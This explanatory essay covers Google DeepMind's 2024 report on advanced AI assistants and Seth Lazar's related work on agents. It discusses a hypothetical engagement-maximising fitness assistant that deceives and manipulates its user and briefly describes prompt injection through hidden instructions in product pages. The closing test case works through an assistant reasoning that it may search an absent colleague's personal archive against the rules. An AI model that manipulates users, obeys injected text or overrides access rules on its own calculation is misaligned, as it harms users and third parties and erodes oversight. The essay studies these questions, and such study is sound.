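# Seth Lazar and Google DeepMind's 2024 Report The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants

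## What is the report, and what was Seth Lazar's part in it?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a book-length report on AI systems that plan and act for their users. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published it in April 2024. It has 57 authors, who aimed to offer "the first systematic treatment" of the ethical and social questions that such systems raise. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling share the lead as equal contributors, and most of the others worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research.

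The authors cite three works by Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics and politics of AI, and thank Lazar, among others, in the acknowledgements. Lazar is not an author of the report.

The report has 20 chapters in six parts. After an introduction, it defines the technology and explains how it works. It then covers alignment, well-being, safety and misuse, the relationship between an assistant and its user, and the effects of assistants on society. The final chapter presents themes and recommendations. Each chapter has its own byline. Gabriel and Keeling alone wrote the chapter on value alignment, where they argue that alignment concerns the assistant, the user, the developer and society together. Ten people wrote the chapter on influence. Gabriel is credited on twelve of the first thirteen chapters.

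### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface. Its function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, as the user expects. An agent here is something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy to pursue a goal.

Chapter 2 illustrates this with a restaurant booking. A user asks the assistant to book a table for the evening. The assistant recognises that it needs more information, so it asks about cuisine, location and time, and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, offers the user some options, and fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. Unlike a calculator, which follows a fixed procedure, the assistant has to work out which steps the goal requires.

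Gabriel and colleagues add two clarifications to prevent misunderstanding of the word "agent." They do not claim that assistants have beliefs and desires. They also reject the view that an assistant is merely an extension of the user's mind, like the notebook in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man with Alzheimer's disease writes down what he can no longer remember. Unlike the notebook, an assistant has enough autonomy to act against its user's wishes, which is why the problem of alignment arises for it.

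To act in line with the user's expectations, an assistant must do more than obey. The user sets the goals, and the assistant has freedom only within them, but it could still pursue the right goal by a method that the user would never have thought of and might not have wanted. It must avoid such surprises or check with the user first.

In chapter 2, Keeling, Gabriel and five co-authors define "AI assistant" in a way meant to be useful for ethical discussion, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They did not try to capture the term's ordinary meaning because they thought it was too new to have a stable one. Their definition depends on what designers intend a system to do, which has a practical advantage over defining an assistant by what it can do. Suppose a system sends an email for its user, but in a way the user did not expect. If an assistant had to act as its user expects,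 this system would not be an assistant. Under their definition, it is an assistant that has malfunctioned, and one can ask what went wrong.

The definition also contains no moral test, so an assistant that makes its user's life worse still counts as an assistant. The chapter's authors say they made this choice because the ethical study of assistants was only beginning and reasonable people disagree about how developers should design them. The choice also keeps the definition from assuming an answer to a question the report examines, which is what a good assistant would be.

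### Ethics ahead of the evidence

In April 2024, advanced AI assistants were new, and few studies existed of their role in people's lives. Gabriel and colleagues dated the earliest ones, among them Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi, to the second half of 2023. The report is therefore a work of anticipatory ethics, which analyses a technology before anyone knows its effects, using the best evidence of where it is heading. The main argument for this approach is that if developers and governments wait until they are sure of the effects, they will probably be too late to intervene effectively or to ask whether anyone should have built the technology in the first place.

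Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it often deals with technologies that do not yet exist. To keep the speculation in check, they draw on evidence about present trends from computer science, psychology, economics and other fields. "Sociotechnical" means that they study the technology together with its users and the institutions around it. For example, the chapter on cooperation describes a problem that nobody could find by testing one assistant with one user. Each assistant may serve its own user faithfully, and yet all the users may end up worse off than if their assistants had cooperated.

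Groups of ethicists, scientists, engineers and designers wrote a series of overlapping studies, and the authors sought "extensive feedback" from outside experts. Subject experts did most of the writing, and Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that research with the direct participation of affected groups would have added a good deal. They also warn that the report may miss risks that will become evident only once people use assistants widely.

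### From the ethics of war to AI

Lazar worked on the ethics of war before turning to this subject. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in English literature, followed by a doctorate in political theory at Oxford on war and the special duties that people owe to those close to them. Lazar joined the Australian National University in 2011 and in 2016 published *Sparing Civilians*, which defends the principle that killing civilians in war is worse than killing soldiers. Much of Lazar's work from these years concerns risk, particularly how moral rules apply when people do not know what their actions will cause.

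Lazar turned to AI at the end of that decade, leading a project at the university called Humanising Machine Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. Lazar also founded a research group there, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which launched in April 2022, according to its website. (Normative theory is the study of how people and institutions ought to act.) Lazar gave the Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford in 2023, and a book that grew out of them, *The Algorithmic City*, is due from Oxford University Press in 2026.

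Lazar is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy, according to the university's profile page, *Seth Lazar*. The date of the move is less clear, because Lazar gives 2026 as the start of the post, while MINT Lab says the lab relocated in January 2025.

### Why Lazar is not an author

Lazar is not among the 57 people listed as authors of the report. Five of the 57 had no Google affiliation, and two of these were academic philosophers, Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh and Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology, so working outside Google does not by itself explain Lazar's absence. Lazar's name is also missing from the bylines of chapters 1 to 13, which include the chapters on alignment, influence and relationships that cite Lazar's work.

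Lazar's CV does not list the report either, though it is detailed enough to include a 2024 paper on openly released AI models with a long list of authors, a 2023 Australian report on generative AI to which Lazar was a "contributing author", several podcast interviews, and comments on draft AI principles for the US Department of Defense. MINT Lab's publication list also omits the report. An omission from a CV would be weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with the report's own list.

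In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Lazar, among others, for "feedback and contributions", which fits their account of having consulted outside experts. This is good evidence that Lazar gave some help before publication. A "contribution" might be a page of comments on a draft, a suggestion in conversation, or something more substantial, and because the authors thank a group of people in the same words, one cannot tell what came from Lazar. It is also unclear which chapters Lazar saw and whether the authors took the advice. The acknowledgement does not show that Lazar agreed with the report, since authors regularly thank people who objected to what they read.

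### The three works by Lazar that the report cites

Citations give a firmer idea of where Lazar's thinking enters the text, but the authors may have cited a work because they found it relevant, without having learned the point from it.

The introduction cites "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a short piece that Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published in *Science* in 2023. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical approach to AI safety was inadequate, because even if engineers made a system do exactly what its makers want, this would leave open whether the makers should have such a system and who should decide. They called for a sociotechnical approach instead. In their account of method, Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling use the piece as one of two examples of recent calls for sociotechnical foresight about AI. Their use of it is fair but brief, and they do not take up its title's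 question about who should set the terms of AI safety.

"Power and AI" is a chapter, dated 2022, that Lazar wrote for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Lazar starts by observing that companies and governments increasingly exercise power over people through automated systems, which affect what people can find out, have and do. Lazar thinks such power can be justified, but not by good results alone. The right people or institutions must also hold the power, and they must follow proper procedures when they use it.

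The report cites this chapter twice. In the report's chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and Keeling observe that the makers of a technology shape the options open to other people. They cite Lazar's remark that this is also true of algorithmic systems, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

The second use is in the chapter on appropriate relationships, where Manzini and five co-authors discuss people who come to depend on an assistant in practical ways. For example, a visually impaired user might not register for a support programme because the assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, the user is left with neither. To describe what is troubling about this, they quote Lazar's definition of "power over" in a footnote. Roughly, A has power over B if A can make decisions that affect B's interests or choices, and B can do nothing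 comparable in return.

The definition fits this case well, and it also fits an actual case in the same chapter. Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, removed some of its features in early 2023. Some users felt that they had lost a friend or a partner, and they had no similar power over the company. Manzini and the co-authors argue from this imbalance that developers have duties of care towards users who depend on them, by analogy with the duties of doctors and therapists. Lazar's concept contributes to this argument, but the conclusion is their own. It concerns how developers should treat the people in their power, whereas Lazar also asks in his chapter what entitles anyone to have that power.

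The remaining work is "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", which the report dates to 2023 and which appeared in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* in 2024. Lazar argues that power over others needs legitimacy and proper authority, and that members of a democratic community must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computer systems they use to reach them. He concludes that a government or company that relies on a system it cannot explain fails in a duty to the whole community, not just to the person the decision affects.

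The chapter on influence cites this paper for a rather different point, in a warning that assistants could weaken a community's power to govern itself if they came to shape public opinion heavily or to mediate democratic processes. Collective self-government matters to Lazar's argument, but the passage does not mention the duty to explain, which is the paper's subject. Gabriel and colleagues place the warning under "self-actualisation harms", a heading that mostly covers threats to a person's own growth and choices.

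These citations are a small part of a report that cites hundreds of works. Removing any of them, except the one for the definition of power, would not change the argument around it.

### Lazar's ties to Google

Lazar later worked for Google. He lists a six-month post there in 2025 as a visiting faculty researcher, at a fifth of full time. MINT Lab says the appointment was at Google DeepMind and dates it to June 2025, fourteen months after the report came out. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also places it at Google DeepMind, in the biography on its *Seth Lazar* page.

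In 2022, two years before the report, Google Research made an unrestricted gift of 10,000 US dollars to support Lazar's work on the social effects of large language models. This is the only Google grant in Lazar's CV, and it is small beside the others. In 2024 the Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded just under a million dollars for a project on language model agents, and OpenAI, a competitor of Google, gave 50,000. Johns Hopkins University and an older biography, MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar*, also list Google among the supporters of his research, without a date or a sum. The 2022 gift shows that Lazar had some connection to Google before the report, but it is not evidence that he had a role in it, since Google gave the money for a separate project.

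Lazar is also connected to the report's first author, Gabriel, whom MINT Lab lists as an affiliate without giving a starting date. The two wrote a 2026 conference paper on AI alignment with nine others.

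## What does the report argue about alignment, manipulation, trust and society?

In the report's chapter on influence, Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant whose developer has trained it to maximise the time and attention users give it. The assistant withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise. It also exploits the user's worries about their body, with a pop-up message urging them to keep exercising so that they will be "date ready". The user keeps going and is injured.

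This is clearly a bad assistant. The report's chapters on alignment, influence, trust and evaluation offer answers to the harder questions of whose interests it serves, what kind of influence it has, why the user trusted it, and how anyone could have found the fault before the injury.

### Four parties and eight failures

Researchers often treat alignment as a relation between one AI system and one person or group. In the simplest version, the system should give people what their choices show they want. The fitness assistant does well by that measure, because its user keeps opening the app. But people's choices can rest on bad information or harm them, so Gabriel and Keeling propose that, in the relation between assistant and user, the assistant should benefit the user when asked and in the way the user expects.

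They then add two more parties. Developers, which may be companies, states or individuals, have aims of their own, such as profit or reputation. Society includes people who never use the assistant but still live with its effects. On this four-party account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

1. the assistant over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the assistant's own goals;
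2. the assistant over society, for example if such manipulation spreads misinformation;
3. the user over society, for example by helping the user to dominate other people;
4. the developer over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals;
5. the developer over society, for example by creating undue risks or weakening valuable institutions;
6. society over the user, for example by limiting the user's freedom too much for the sake of national security.

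Two further failures benefit no one:

7. harm to the user alone, for example when the system breaks;
8. harm to society alone, for example when the system is unfair in a way that helps nobody.

The fitness assistant seems to favour the developer over the user if the developer profits from engagement. If the developer instead chose engagement as a rough measure of healthy exercise, and gains nothing when users hurt themselves, the case is closer to plain harm to the user. The distinction matters in practice because a developer that made a mistake will want to correct the training, while one that profits from the harm needs another reason to stop.

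The developer is never the wronged party in this list. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that an assistant might be aligned but commercially unviable if its strong privacy protections, which users value, deprive the developer of useful data. They also don't count it as a failure if a user frustrates the assistant's goals, because they assume that such assistants have no moral standing.

### Why "helpful, honest and harmless" is not enough

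In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, proposed an influential standard that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling compare their own account with this standard and grant that it has worked well for chatbots. The fitness assistant fails it, being neither honest nor harmless, but Gabriel and Keeling's objections to the standard concern harder cases.

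*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that the examples in Askell and colleagues' standard leave out many harms, especially those that build up over months of use or arise between assistants. The standard also gives little guidance when a person's own interests conflict. For example, a runner may want to finish a marathon on an injured knee, and an assistant can't both help them finish and protect the knee. Askell and colleagues don't define "interests", so the standard doesn't settle which interests count for most.

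Conflicts between people are even harder to resolve, as when an honest answer to one person would reveal another's secret. Gabriel and Keeling doubt that an assistant should simply weigh the benefit against the harm, since people have a right to privacy, and others' convenience does not normally override it. They also object that the standard values honesty only because it serves human interests, when truth, justice and compassion may matter in themselves.

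Their last objection is about legitimacy. Even if a developer picked excellent values, people could still ask, "Who gave you the right to decide?"

### What counts as disproportionate?

The four-party account has its own difficulty because it depends almost entirely on how "disproportionately" is interpreted. Any commercial assistant favours its developer to some extent. A daily reminder to exercise may help the user and also raise the developer's revenue, and the list of failures does not show how many reminders are too many.

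Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge the problem and reply that an intuitive sense of proportion is often enough. When it isn't, they say, the standard should come from principles that a society has reached through fair deliberation and actively endorses. The idea goes back to Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which argued that theorists' main task was to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true principles.

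For most uses of assistants, no society has held such a deliberation. Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that developers often choose the principles privately, drawing on company policies, legal protocols and human rights documents. The people paid to rate a model's answers may also be quite unlike its users, and averaging their ratings can hide minority views.

So Gabriel and Keeling look for ways to approximate a fair process. Developers could consult representative samples of the public or the communities most affected, or they could reinterpret and criticise existing social practices. They could also use hypothetical choices, as in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), which adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. In that experiment, people choose principles for AI without knowing what position they will occupy, so they cannot tailor the principles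 to their own advantage.

These methods do not yet provide what the account requires. Gabriel and Keeling also mention simulated deliberation, but according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), simulations by language models still fail to meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Consulting real people avoids that problem, but the resulting principles can be hard to apply. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* discusses projects that answered a call from OpenAI and notes that most teams aimed to produce general principles, although it is often unclear whether an AI system has upheld a principle or what it should do when two conflict.

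Gabriel and Keeling developed their reply in *A Matter of Principle?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. The report uses fair principles to explain what "disproportionately" means, while the paper proposes aligning AI with such principles. Gabriel and Keeling argue that "helpful, honest and harmless" and alignment with human intentions both give too little guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect many parties. They also argue that both approaches have the wrong kind of justification, because they neglect the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. They claim that principles from a fair process can meet this need, form a complete set that is sensitive to context, and reveal forms of misalignment that others have overlooked.

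The claim to completeness is the most doubtful. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. Razeghi cites the data that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, where the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of cases. Someone then has to interpret them, and a fair process for choosing principles does not by itself make the interpretation fair.

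Schuster and Kilov (2025), two philosophers connected with Lazar's MINT Lab, examine current alignment techniques in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They consider crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which one model trains another to follow a written list of principles. They conclude that none of these gives people good enough reason to believe a model's morally controversial answers, or gives those answers political legitimacy. This suggests that Gabriel and Keeling's ideal is a long way from what developers can now build, though it does not refute their view, since they also want something better than private choices by developers.

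The four-party account is therefore more useful for identifying failures than for settling close cases. The verdict on the fitness assistant doesn't require actually carrying out a fair process, because hardly any such process would approve of hiding the risk of injury to sell more advertising or subscriptions. But the right number of reminders is still an open question.

### Persuasion and manipulation

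A fitness assistant is useful only if it influences its user. In the chapter on influence, El-Sayed and nine co-authors distinguish five ways an assistant can do this.

- **Rational persuasion** gives a person reasons. The assistant might explain that exercise improves cardiovascular health.
- **Manipulation** typically bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias.
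- **Deception** aims to make a person believe something false.
- **Coercion** leaves a person no acceptable alternative, usually because of a threat.
- **Exploitation** takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. Someone who sells water at a huge price to a traveller dying of thirst exploits the traveller, even though both gain from the sale.

The categories overlap, as the fitness assistant shows. Its silence about the risks is manipulation, and perhaps also deception if the user comes to believe the routine is safe. The pop-up about dating manipulates the user by exploiting an insecurity. There is no coercion, because the user can delete the app.

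El-Sayed and colleagues avoid some disputes about these definitions. They say manipulation is commonly hidden but don't claim it must be, and one of them, Michael Klenk, has argued that there are counterexamples to that stronger claim. They also doubt that an assistant can literally intend to deceive. This makes little difference to the user, since a false statement can mislead with or without intent.

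The report treats rational persuasion as usually acceptable and the other four kinds of influence as usually needing a defence, but it does not make this a rule. Good reasons can still lead someone into harm. A person deciding whether to become a parent may also have a right to find out for themselves who they will become, free even from well-reasoned pressure. The report judges particular cases by considering harm, autonomy and dignity, and then details such as the influencer's intent, how visible the influence is, who benefits, and what the relationship leads people to expect. For example, people expect advertising from a company but not from a friend or a therapist, and an assistant may come to seem like either of those.

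The chapter matches six sources of influence with remedies. El-Sayed and colleagues state a drawback only for limiting memory, which makes an assistant less familiar but also less useful. The other drawbacks in the table are ones the remedies seem likely to have.

| Source of influence | Proposed remedies | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seems trustworthy and familiar | Less use of phrases such as "I feel"; a non-human voice; limits on memory and personalisation | A less useful assistant |
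| It seems to be an authority | Labels on search results; easy fact-checking; reminders of its limits; less authoritative wording | More work for users, who may learn to ignore the reminders |
| It exploits vulnerabilities | Age checks; a default "safe mode"; monitoring for signs of distress; prompts to take a break | Less privacy, and fewer topics that users can discuss |
| It gives false information | Search and citations; advice to check facts; watermarks on AI-generated content | Slower answers, and false confidence when a cited source is wrong |
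| It hides its aims | Documentation; notices when it tries to influence the user; reasons for its recommendations | More to read, and disclosures that can mislead if they are partial |
| It applies emotional pressure | Limits on flattery, bullying and gaslighting | Loss of the firm encouragement that some users want |

The report's remedy for hidden aims is its weakest. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that an assistant could give the user a "plausible rationale" for its advice, but a manipulative fitness assistant could do that too. It could truthfully say that it promotes health without mentioning that it also promotes engagement. They give this as an example of selective transparency, and conclude that only full transparency protects users.

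The limits on pressure also need to be set carefully. A user might ask the assistant to nag them on days when they would rather stay in bed, and the report accepts that such prompts can help people reach long-term goals. These prompts differ from the pop-up about dating because the user chose them for a purpose of their own.

Several of these remedies would also reduce engagement, so a developer that earns money from engagement has little reason to adopt them. This makes it important to know when users should trust developers.

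### Trust in the assistant and in its developer

In the chapter on trust, Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence, the belief that it can do what it is supposed to do, from trust in its alignment, the belief that it is on the user's side. People can have either kind of trust in the assistant or in the developer, so they have four judgements to get right.

The injured user's trust may have been only partly misplaced. The assistant may have a great deal of information about exercise, and its developer may be able to keep health data secure. The user's mistake was to infer from this competence that the assistant's advice served the user's health and that the developer wanted it to.

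The chapter gives several reasons why such mistakes are likely. Marketing exaggerates what AI can do, and conversational systems sound believable even when they are wrong. Human-like behaviour encourages affection, even in people who know they are talking to a machine. People may also extend some of their trust in doctors to an assistant that gives medical advice, though its developer is not bound by a doctor's professional duties. Too little trust is also a problem, since people may refuse help that would have been good for them. The aim is well-calibrated trust, which matches how competent and well aligned the assistant and its developer are.

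Some philosophers argue that one can rely on a machine but not trust it, because it has no motives or commitments. Gabriel and colleagues use "trust" more broadly, partly because people may trust an assistant through trusting its makers. They still find the objection useful because it draws attention to the people behind the machine.

They propose safeguards at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers should test whether an assistant is safe and aligned, study how its features affect users' trust, and monitor it after release.
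- **Organisational practices.** Developers should publish evidence for specific claims about their assistants, document appropriate and inappropriate uses, and have teams independent of the builders test the models.
- **Third-party governance.** Regulators, auditors and civil society groups should check that these practices work, hold developers to account and give users a way to seek redress.

The report argues that the first two levels are not enough, because developers have competing incentives and their internal ethics processes may lack force. A company can improve its reputation by making a commitment and lose little by breaking it. This is a notable concession in a report written mostly by a developer's employees, and it applies well to the fitness case, where the fault lies in what the company chose to reward.

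Outside oversight can be difficult because it is sometimes unclear who is responsible when an assistant causes an injury. For example, a small firm may build a fitness assistant on a large company's model. The large company cannot foresee every use of the model, and the small firm may not have full access to it.

The chapter also suggests that the more evidence people have about an assistant, the less they need to trust anyone, which changes what well-calibrated trust means. Many of its recommendations would therefore replace trust with checking, which helps only if the checks test for the right things.

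### When every assistant serves its own user

Now suppose the developer fixes the fitness assistant so that it is honest and serves only its user's health. Problems can still arise once many people use one.

Hughes and three co-authors introduce the problem through the example of Rita, who likes Japanese food, and Robert, who prefers Italian. Each has an assistant, and the assistants must agree on a restaurant. They have to work out what both people want, decide how much to reveal, make commitments and follow shared conventions. If Rita's assistant commits first by booking the sushi restaurant, Robert has little choice but to go along. The assistant that commits fastest serves its user best, but Robert may trust Rita less without realising that her assistant caused this.

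The chapter also discusses collective action problems, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each person gains by defecting. It has no payoff table, but we can build one using the example of a gym with few places. Suppose each assistant can either book one slot for its user, or book several in case plans change and cancel the spares late. Higher numbers mean a better week of exercise for that user.

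| | Robert's assistant books one slot | Robert's assistant books several |
|---|---|---|
| **Rita's assistant books one slot** | Rita 3, Robert 3 | Rita 1, Robert 4 |
| **Rita's assistant books several** | Rita 4, Robert 1 | Rita 2, Robert 2 |

Rita's assistant does better for her by booking several slots, whatever Robert's does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if his books one, and 2 instead of 1 if his books several. The same is true for Robert's assistant, so both book several and each user gets 2, when each would have had 3 if both assistants had booked one.

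Under the four-party account, the result is a harm that benefits no one, even though each assistant has done its best for its user. People face such problems without AI too, but social norms and concern for reputation often restrain them. Hughes and his co-authors worry that assistants will give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without those restraints.

The gym could solve its problem by limiting each person to one booking. Other cases are harder to settle with a rule. Hughes and his co-authors ask whether someone should buy a ticket for a fireworks show that they can see well from the street, and doubt that anyone could write in advance all the rules that assistants would need. They also see an opportunity, because assistants may be able to make commitments that others can verify. If each assistant could prove that it would book one slot as long as the other did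 the same, Rita and Robert would both get 3.

### The gap in evaluation

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish three levels of evaluation for an assistant: the model's outputs, the assistant's interactions with people, and its effects on society. They find that existing evaluations concentrate on the model's outputs and largely neglect the other two levels. They call this neglect an "evaluation gap".

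The fitness assistant could pass a test of its outputs if everything it said about exercise was true. To find the manipulation, researchers would have to track what it leaves out over weeks of use and how users respond. To find the booking problem, they would have to study many users and assistants together, along with people at the gym who have no assistant. Harms that nobody measures are more likely to continue, because measurements can prompt developers or regulators to act. The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants also calls for more people from affected groups to help decide what to measure, since developers may otherwise test what is easy to test.

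Better tests before release would close only part of the gap. Hughes and his co-authors think small controlled experiments can't feasibly model the effects of assistants on a whole society, so some of the evidence can come only from real use. This is awkward for the report, which argues for anticipatory ethics on the grounds that if we wait for certainty, it may be too late to act. They propose releasing assistants cautiously, continuing to measure the effects, including on non-users, and perhaps giving regulators the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant, much as aviation manufacturers must recall faulty products.

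## How does Lazar's own work on AI agents compare with the report?

In April 2024, the month Google DeepMind published the report, Lazar posted an essay on much the same technology. *Frontier AI Ethics*, lightly updated from a piece for the magazine *Aeon*, is about language model agents, in which a large language model directs other software and takes unsupervised sequences of actions towards a goal. An advanced AI assistant can be such an agent, but the category also includes agents that are not assistants, such as the autonomous cyberattacker Lazar gives as an example.

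Lazar thought the debate about generative AI had split into two camps. One saw the same harms as in earlier AI, such as concentrated wealth and exploitative labour, and the other feared that far more powerful systems would wipe out humanity. He found some merit in both, but wrote instead about the changes that agents were most likely to bring within five to ten years.

He begins by crediting developers for their progress. Before ChatGPT, he writes, people who got access to a generative model soon got it to produce hateful text, and its makers withdrew it within days. Developers changed this largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well on those predictions.

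Lazar also informally tested GPT-4 by asking it to play an assistance robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. The model offered to carry the bags rather than hold the child's hand, which might make both of them uncomfortable, and allowed that the woman might refuse help. Lazar took this as a sign that the model is skilled at noticing what matters morally in a scene, though he presents it as an anecdote.

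Lazar had two doubts about whether the same training would work for agents. People who rate a chatbot judge its text, which is the behaviour the training is meant to shape. An agent also acts, so good ratings for what it writes may not carry over to what it does, and its mistakes can be more serious. His other doubt is political. A model trained on a list of principles has to trade them off, and developers use the result to limit what users can do. He argues that this power is on its face illegitimate if nobody has explicit control over the trade-offs.

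Lazar's practical suggestion is close to the report's. A model that can handle moral concepts can follow an instruction to pursue its goal only when the downsides are reasonable and to check with the user when unsure.

### Companions, attention guardians and universal intermediaries

Lazar expected three kinds of agent to spread, beginning with AI companions. He says a companion hosted by a company would be like a beloved pet or friend held hostage. A new owner could instruct every companion to nudge its user towards certain political views. The report discusses users' similar dependence on Replika and concludes that developers owe their users care. Lazar is more troubled that a company can own the relationship at all.

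An attention guardian would choose what its user sees online. It would learn the user's preferences by talking with them, and could even be mildly paternalistic, provided it was open about this.

A universal intermediary would sit between a person and all their digital technology. If someone asked it to buy a washing machine, it would compare models, read reviews, pay and arrange delivery, and the buyer would never visit a shop's website. Whoever shapes this assistant would decide which machines the buyer hears about. Lazar thought such a system could give a company extraordinary power over its users, or free them from companies' control if they could run it themselves. In 2024 he saw a security obstacle to building one, known as prompt injection. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so a seller could hijack the assistant by hiding an instruction in a product page.

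### An agent in place of the feed

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) develops the attention guardian into a fuller proposal. Social media platforms typically gather a set of possible posts, rank them largely by predicted engagement, and then adjust the order, for example to add variety. Lazar and his co-authors find four faults in this approach. It depends on mass surveillance, and it favors large platforms because more users supply more data. It treats clicks as preferences, though people often click on things they would rather not want. It also leaves users little deliberate control over their own attention.

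Their alternative has four parts: a description of the user's preferences and relevant social values in ordinary language, which the user can correct; a record of what the user has already seen; a way of finding new material, on a platform or across the open web; and a model that ranks this material using the description and the record. Someone who follows AI research could get one digest drawn from journals, mailing lists and forums, without visiting a particular platform. Because the ranking would depend on the model's grasp of language, the system would not need to track what millions of people scroll through.

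Security is the hardest problem for this proposal. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets a detailed model of the user and can act in the user's name. Lazar and colleagues reply that the threat is serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That is doubtful, because a conventional feed can show people bad content but can't send emails for them. The reply is more convincing for an agent that can only read and rank content, which would still fix most of the faults they list. They accept that such questions can only be settled by building and testing full systems.

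### Two shopping assistants

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, extend the argument from feeds to nearly everything people do online. They classify an intermediary by whether it represents one side or goes between both, whose interests it serves, and how far it determines what the two sides can do together. A good lawyer represents one client and serves that client's interests. A large online marketplace goes between buyers and sellers, takes a cut, and sets the terms on which they meet.

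A platform agent has the same structure as the marketplace, while an agent advocate is more like the lawyer. The washing machine example illustrates what Kapoor and colleagues think is at stake.

| | Assistant run by a platform | Assistant that answers only to its user |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The platform's servers | The user's own device or an encrypted private cloud |
| Which machines it favours | Perhaps the platform's own brand, or sellers who advertise or share revenue | Those that suit the buyer |
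| What it learns about the buyer | The platform can use it to influence later choices | The buyer controls it |
| What happens if the buyer leaves | A new assistant has to learn their habits from scratch | The buyer can take their data along |
| Who sets its rules | The platform | The user, within common safety standards |

The platform's version is more likely. Platforms already have the users and the data, they have spent billions on AI and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore ask governments for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards that let agents work together safely, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out users' agents.

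*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper led by Alan Chan and co-authored by Lazar, deals with the shared systems that agents would need. These systems would attribute actions to an agent or its user, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. For example, if a buyer's assistant orders ten washing machines by mistake, the seller needs to know whose assistant it was and how to undo the order. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also suggest clearinghouses that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

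Kapoor and his co-authors raise the most damaging objection themselves. The profit motive that corrupts platforms would also act on the companies that make agent advocates, and a loyal assistant could become a platform agent once it had enough users. They answer that public policy can counter this, and that agents can weaken platforms' hold by working across several services at once. This answer depends heavily on government action, but they think the United States is unlikely to pass broad AI or platform regulation, and they note its poor record of major antitrust action against such companies.

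They also overstate their case when they call agent advocates a "pareto improvement" on the default, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Elsewhere they concede that a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier and might embolden malicious users, and anyone defrauded by such a user would be worse off. Their claim assumes that suitable safety and governance arrangements are in place, but nobody has yet built those arrangements.

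### The paper with Gabriel

An assistant that serves only its user can harm other people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar and Gabriel co-wrote, considers how an agent should act when people's interests conflict.

Contractualism is the view that people with different values should settle what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. The paper starts from this ideal, but an agent can't bring together everyone it affects each time it acts, and even simulating their negotiation takes time and computing power. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that the agent should approximate the agreement, and put in more effort only when it's worth it.

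They describe two ways to save effort. The agent can simplify the process, moving from real negotiation to a simulated one and then to a stored result. It can also simplify the content, moving from a decision about one case to a general rule. "Don't read other people's files" takes little effort to apply because it stores the outcome of a bargain people would usually strike. On this view, a rule is a shortcut, and an agent that understands the rule's purpose can also tell when it no longer fits.

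To choose between methods, the agent compares benefit with cost. Levine and her co-authors measure mutual benefit by the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together each person's gain relative to not cooperating. From this they subtract the cost of the method, and the agent picks the method with the highest expected result:

*expected value = expected product of everyone's gains − cost of the method*

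In one of their test cases, an AI assistant needs an old work email to keep a project on schedule. The email is in the personal archive of Chloe, a team member who is travelling and can't be reached. The team stands to gain a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security, and Chloe would share in both. Under the rules, the assistant should not search a colleague's archive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieving the email is worth 4 to the director and 3 to Chloe, and that applying the rule takes 1 unit of effort while simulating a negotiation takes 5. Under the rule, the email stays where it is, so nobody gains and the result is 0 − 1 = −1. In the simulation, Chloe agrees and the result is 4 × 3 − 5 = 7, so the simulation is the better choice. If both methods led the assistant to leave the archive alone, the results would be −1 and −5, and the rule would be better.

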